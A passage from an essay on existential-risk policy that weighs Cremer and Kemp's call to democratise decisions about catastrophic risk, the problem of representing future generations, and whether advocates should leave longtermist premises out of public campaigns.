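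They don't have a survey of how many people accept all three, but they offer some indirect evidence. In one poll of philosophers, fewer than a quarter identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 percent of respondents were men. Most research on existential risk takes place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with money from a few very rich donors.

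Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual moral view may be true, but they argue that nobody knows which view is correct, so it is dangerous to base decisions about everyone's risks on just one. Such a view affects even the definition of the problem. Under Bostrom's definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe. The view can also make extreme measures look reasonable. In 2019 Bostrom discussed global surveillance in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones, as a defence against technologies that might let small groups destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would use the threat of extinction as an excuse for such powers. The threat of nuclear war had already led the United States to give its president sole authority to order a nuclear attack.

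"Democratising Risk" (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) calls for citizens' assemblies to discuss what futures people prefer, and for ordinary citizens to approve policies before governments adopt them. It argues that people have a right to help decide their own future, and that large, varied groups make fewer mistakes than small groups of similar people. It also argues that voters would stop the worst proposals, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of settling the galaxy.

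People disagree less about extinction itself than this criticism suggests. Cremer and Kemp expect nearly everyone to want to avoid it, and the surveys support them. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can still want better vaccines, because a pandemic might kill their family. The charge of being unrepresentative is much stronger against the views that technological stagnation is a catastrophe or that surveillance is acceptable to prevent one. For this reason, Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of what kind of future would be best.

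Their claim that democracies judge better is more plausible for some questions than for others. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that if 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right 99.9 percent of the time, but if each has a 45 percent chance, it will almost always be wrong. Voters know a lot about what they value and what burdens they can bear. They know less about the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and they may share the same mistakes, as participants did in the experiment on dividing a budget. Assemblies that hear from experts should do better than polls, though experts can share mistakes too.

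Cremer and Kemp also cite polls in which citizens are more cautious than their governments, with little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. But voters who support climate action have often rejected carbon taxes. If people in a democratic process are asked only which dangers they want to avoid, and not what they would give up to avoid them, the public will look more cautious than it is.

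Cremer wrote about the paper's reception in an online post, also called *Democratising Risk*. One reader replied that the paper covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democracy. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list unanswered questions, and that a critique of the whole field had to be broad.

People not yet born have no vote, so present voters can accept benefits and leave the danger to others. In Pettigrew's long futures, 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, and they would outvote today's population on every question if they could. But somebody alive today would have to cast their votes. Experts who claimed to speak for future generations would have enormous power, and nobody in those generations could contradict them. Their absence is a good reason for present voters to protect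 them, for example by keeping irreversible decisions rare, but it doesn't give any minority the right to decide on their behalf.

The post also raised doubts about how well the field corrects its own errors. According to Cremer, some senior researchers tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Several funders replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, offered to help find money for more of it. These replies suggest the researchers' fear was exaggerated. But if researchers keep quiet because they expect punishment, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and outside disagreement deserves more attention.

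### Which reasons to give the public

An advocate can also avoid disagreement by leaving out the premises that people reject. Scott Alexander (2022), a widely read blogger, recommends something close to this in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*. He finds longtermism interesting as philosophy but thinks that "in practical and branding situations it rarely adds value". He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. If AI might kill people who are alive today, advocates don't need to persuade anyone to care about the distant future. Several prominent forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, which strengthens this part of his case.

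MacAskill replied that people who care mainly about the present and people who care mainly about the far future may agree on what to do only for a while. New evidence, or a large increase in funding for the most obvious safety work, could lead them to disagree. He was uneasy about any campaign that promoted something other than its organisers' fundamental beliefs, or a weaker version of them. He preferred to combine warnings about existential risk with a modest longtermism that does not claim the far future outweighs everything else. He also cited tests in which the two kinds of message did about equally well with educated members of the public. Another participant thought that the most successful messages were really about risk, so the tests do not clearly favour either side.

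Leaving out a premise is harmless when the policy doesn't depend on it. Suppose two programmes cost the same. One would save an average of 20 million living people from ordinary pandemics. The other would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which would save an average of 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Anyone who counts only living people should choose the first. A longtermist may choose the second for the sake of future generations. If the longtermist then tells voters only that extinction would kill them and their children, every statement is true, but voters never hear the actual reason for choosing that programme. If the second programme would save 30 million living people, it would be the better choice whether or not future generations counted, and the campaign could fairly leave them out.

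Most of Shulman and Thornley's package is like the second programme with the higher number, but their refuges for rebuilding civilisation are not. An advocate who wants public money for refuges has to say that they are for future people. Otherwise voters would be agreeing to a trade they don't know about, and nobody could object to the premise behind it.

Alexander's preferred term, "existential risk", can cause a similar misunderstanding, because most people who hear it probably think only of everyone dying. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists repeatedly report Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century as a one-in-six chance of extinction. A voter who supports a policy because of that number may have a different danger in mind from the one Ord estimated.
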